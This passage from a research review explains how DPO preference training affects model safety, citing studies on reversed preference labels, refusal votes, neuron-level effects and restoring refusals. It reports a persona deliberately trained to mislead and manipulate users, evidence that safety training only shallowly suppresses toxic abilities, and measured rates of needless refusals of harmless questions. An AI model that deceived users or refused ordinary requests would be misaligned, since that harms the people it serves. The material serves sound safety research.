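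The symmetry is also imperfect in real networks. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. If the two resulting parameter changes were exact opposites, their cosine similarity would be −1, but the measured values ranged from −0.47 to −0.71. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, because repeating a run on Llama 3.1 8B with a different random seed gave almost the same change (similarity of about 0.998). Training with the original labels and training with swapped labels must therefore produce some changes in common. Likelihood displacement could be one of them, since it can occur whichever answer is marked as chosen.

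### Rude answers and harmful answers

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model to write a glowing review under an invented customer's name. A provocative answer might be, "Five stars from the owner? Nobody will suspect a thing. Try asking a customer." A toxic one might call him a pathetic loser. Neither helps him with the deception. A harmful answer might politely supply the fake review.

A detector built to find toxic language can miss harmful assistance. Liang and colleagues scored several versions of Llama 3.1 8B for harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge, and for toxicity, with Perspective, Google's automatic detector. A version trained with an RLHF method called Reward Soup scored 8.6 for harmlessness, and one trained with a DPO variant called BFPO scored 5.9. Perspective ranked them the other way round, with toxicity scores of 0.066 for Reward Soup and 0.051 for BFPO on a scale from 0 to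 1. Both toxicity scores are very low, so neither model's answers were rude, but the BFPO model was much more likely to give unsafe ones.

A model trained to be sarcastic can still refuse requests. The sarcastic Llama that mocked a user for wanting steroids also declined to help, perhaps because the constitution that Maiya and colleagues wrote for this persona includes an instruction to deflect inappropriate questions with sarcasm. Their sample answers don't show how often the persona refuses, so anyone who trains a similar one would need to measure that.

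Preference pairs for a provocative persona need the same care as pairs for a funny one. The model can learn tone from a pair in which both answers decline the request, one drily and the other stiffly, but it may learn to comply if the witty answers in the dataset are also the ones that comply. More generally, training on preferences that reverse safety judgements can weaken a model's refusals.

### Votes against refusals

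Preferences for toxic, harmful or provocative answers can arise without anyone wanting a harmful model. Someone whose request is refused gets nothing from that answer, so they naturally vote for the other one. Often the vote is fair, because the refusal was needless. But the preference pair records only the vote, not whether the refusal was needless or sensible.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured this tendency in several widely used datasets. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recognisable parts, to find 32 recurring differences per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated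 how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

| Source of the preferences | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare two models | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
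| PRISM, conversations about values | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

LMArena users disliked refusals more than any other feature, and their votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. But Anthropic's annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. A developer who combines the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusing, and the result will depend partly on how many pairs come from each.

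With a gap of 31 points, a refusal wins about 35% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer that doesn't refuse. This preference is fairly mild, but a low β amplifies it. At β = 0.1, the best policy for such votes would divide the odds of refusing by (65.5/34.5)¹⁰, or about 600, though an ordinary training run stops far short of this.

The method describes only part of what drives people's choices. Its features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. When annotators had explained a choice in writing, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, against 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features are also only correlated with people's choices, so an answer with a given feature may have won for some other reason. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn a feature from the pairs even if that feature didn't cause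 the votes.

They then used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and relabelled them. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2 without reducing overall performance. Relabelling is a stronger correction than deletion. Each pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, so deleting a pair removes its push on the model, while swapping its labels creates an equal push in the opposite direction. RewardBench 2 tests how well a model ranks answers, so a policy trained on the corrected pairs would still need a separate test of what it writes.

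Relabelling also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, which is easy to defend for toxic content but harder when the voters rejected a refusal that was merely overcautious. Swapping the labels on every vote against a refusal would also teach the model to refuse harmless requests. An audit can at least show the developer which votes relabelling would affect. Movva and colleagues' approach is especially useful for finding unexpected preferences because it starts from differences between the answers, while Wojtowicz and colleagues start from reasons proposed by a language model.

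### A persona trained to mislead

Maiya and colleagues trained their malicious persona as a test case for safety research. Its constitution describes an assistant that gives plausible but misleading advice, plays down risks and is rarely openly hostile. Many of the chosen answers were therefore subtly wrong replies to ordinary questions.

When the trained models could choose which traits to show, they became more argumentative and less remorseful. Their malice was often subtle. When a user who was fed up with their husband asked for advice, the trained Llama asked sympathetic questions that steered the user towards ending the marriage. Maiya and colleagues contrast this with a model from another study, which suggested having the husband killed. The Llama's reply is harder to recognise as malicious because a reader could easily mistake it for ordinary support.

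The persona also lowered scores on several tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.4 → 53.9 | 74.1 → 73.5 | 60.6 → 56.8 |
| ARC Challenge, school science | 59.2 → 41.9 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 59.0 → 49.3 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 45.9 → 34.1 | 54.7 → 35.6 | 43.9 → 35.8 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 60.8 → 56.7 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

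Maiya and colleagues suggest that the training may have worked as intended, since the constitution calls for misleading answers and the models learned to give them. The largest drops in score are on tests that draw on factual knowledge, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't account for all the results. Qwen had the same kind of training, and its MMLU score barely fell. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points, but it also fell by 7 with the loving persona, so part of the drop probably has nothing to do with malice.

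The scores can't show whether a model has lost a fact or learned to prefer a wrong answer. A truth probe like the one Sturgeon and colleagues applied to historical characters might help distinguish the two. The scores don't isolate the effect of DPO either, because the models had also gone through the introspection stage. In manual tests of Llama, the version with DPO alone was more subtly manipulative than the final one, but it often went back to being an ordinary helpful assistant. Maiya and colleagues leave open whether it had slipped out of character or was pretending to be helpful.

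### What DPO changes inside the network

Two studies examined neurons in language models to find out whether DPO removes the ability to produce toxic text or only suppresses it. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each neuron adds its own vector to this one, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some of these added vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

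In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small and already old model, to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with only a slight loss of fluency.

DPO had hardly changed the parameters. Every part of the network, including the vectors that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Those vectors had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up and shifted the residual stream away from the values that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic abilities rather than removing them. They confirmed this by undoing the shift, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

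Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models and found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of the drop in toxicity. In each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons were responsible, toxicity should fall as far as it does with DPO. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different detector from the one Lee and colleagues used.

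| Version of the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, with the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, with four larger groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 2.5% in Gemma. Changing the four larger groups reproduced most or all of it. These groups contain every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity during DPO, a little over half of the total. Some of these neurons promote toxic words and became less active, while others suppress such words and became more active. The remaining neurons moved towards toxicity. Leaving out their changes is probably why changing the four groups had a larger effect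 than DPO itself in two of the models.

Yang and colleagues used this finding to reduce toxicity without training. They shifted the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1%, in whichever direction opposed toxicity. This matched DPO's score on Llama and beat it on the other three models, although general language quality fell somewhat on one of their two measures.

The two studies reach different conclusions about where the change lies, but both indicate that the model keeps its toxic abilities. Yang and colleagues argue that these abilities are only weakly suppressed and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. That is plausible, but the experiments show how widely DPO spreads its changes, not how large a disturbance would undo them. Both groups suspect that the pressure to stay close to the reference model keeps the changes small and scattered. If so, this pressure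 may leave the model's safety training shallow while protecting its fluency.

This evidence concerns toxic language in continuations of short prompts. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour and may work differently inside the network. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons for other pairs of opposite traits, such as biased and unbiased text, but leave testing this to later work.

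### Combining models trained on opposite preferences

Training on opposite preferences can also make a model safer. Liang and colleagues used human judgements that rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For each quality, they trained one model to prefer it and another to prefer its opposite. They then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's and called the difference a preference vector. Adding the two vectors to the starting model makes it more helpful and more harmless.

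The subtraction is useful because opposite runs also change the model in some of the same ways. Suppose a model has two parameters, and training for harmlessness changes them by (2, 1) while training against it changes them by (−2, 1). The cosine similarity of these changes is −0.6, close to the measured values. Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0), which removes the change both runs share and keeps the change that depends on the labels.

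On Llama 3.1 8B, Liang and colleagues got a harmlessness score of 3.25 when they added the full vectors, compared with 1.27 when they added only the changes from the two "for" models. Part of this gain may come from the full vectors being longer, since with similarities like those they measured, the difference between two equally long changes is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one.

The next table compares the method with four others on the same model. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the last column shows how often each model refused harmless factual questions.

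| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup (RLHF) | 5.8 | 8.6 | 18.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 | 21.2% |
| BFPO (DPO variant) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.5% |
| DPO, safety first | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1% |

Preference vectors are nearly as harmless as the RLHF methods and refuse about half as many harmless questions. The two other DPO methods refuse even fewer, but they are much less safe. In a small test with human raters, preference vectors scored highest on helpfulness, but both RLHF methods scored somewhat higher than they did on harmlessness.

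The strength of each vector can be changed in seconds after training, without retraining the model. A negative strength reverses a trait, which is useful for neutral traits like verbosity. Liang and colleagues also added vectors for honesty and emotionally supportive answers. With all four vectors, the model improved on every quality compared with the starting model, but it was less helpful and less harmless than with the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors alone. The approach also requires someone to train a model against harmlessness, and access to that model needs to be restricted. The same is true of the malicious persona, and Maiya and colleagues restrict access to its weights.

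### Restoring refusals and checking the result

A company that uses an open model fine-tuned by someone else may not know whether its safety training is intact. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ways to repair models with weakened safety. They retrained weakened versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with DPO, ORPO or one of four forms of SFT. In the DPO pairs, the safe answer was chosen and the unsafe one was rejected.

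DPO restored the most safety overall, although other methods did better in some cases, depending on how the model had lost its refusals. It also reduced general ability the most, as measured by four tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Llama 3.1 became notably less capable, while Gemma 2 stayed about as capable as before. A safety dataset that covered a wider range of harms worked better than a narrower one.

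Some versions of Gemma 2 kept their refusals despite attempts to weaken them, but extra safety training with certain methods then made their answers less safe. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, DPO on pairs of refusals made two models refuse less. A trainer should therefore test a model before deciding to repair it, and again afterwards.

Such a test needs more than one score. Liang and colleagues found that a toxicity detector can give the less safe of two models the better score, and that a safer model may also refuse more harmless questions. The malicious persona shows why factual questions are worth including, since misleading answers can be polite. Zhang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models to judge safety on 1,900 unsafe questions. On a sample, these verdicts had an agreement of 0.84 with human annotators. Using the same questions and judges before and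 after training reduces the effect of judging errors on the comparison, because a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both scores in much the same way.
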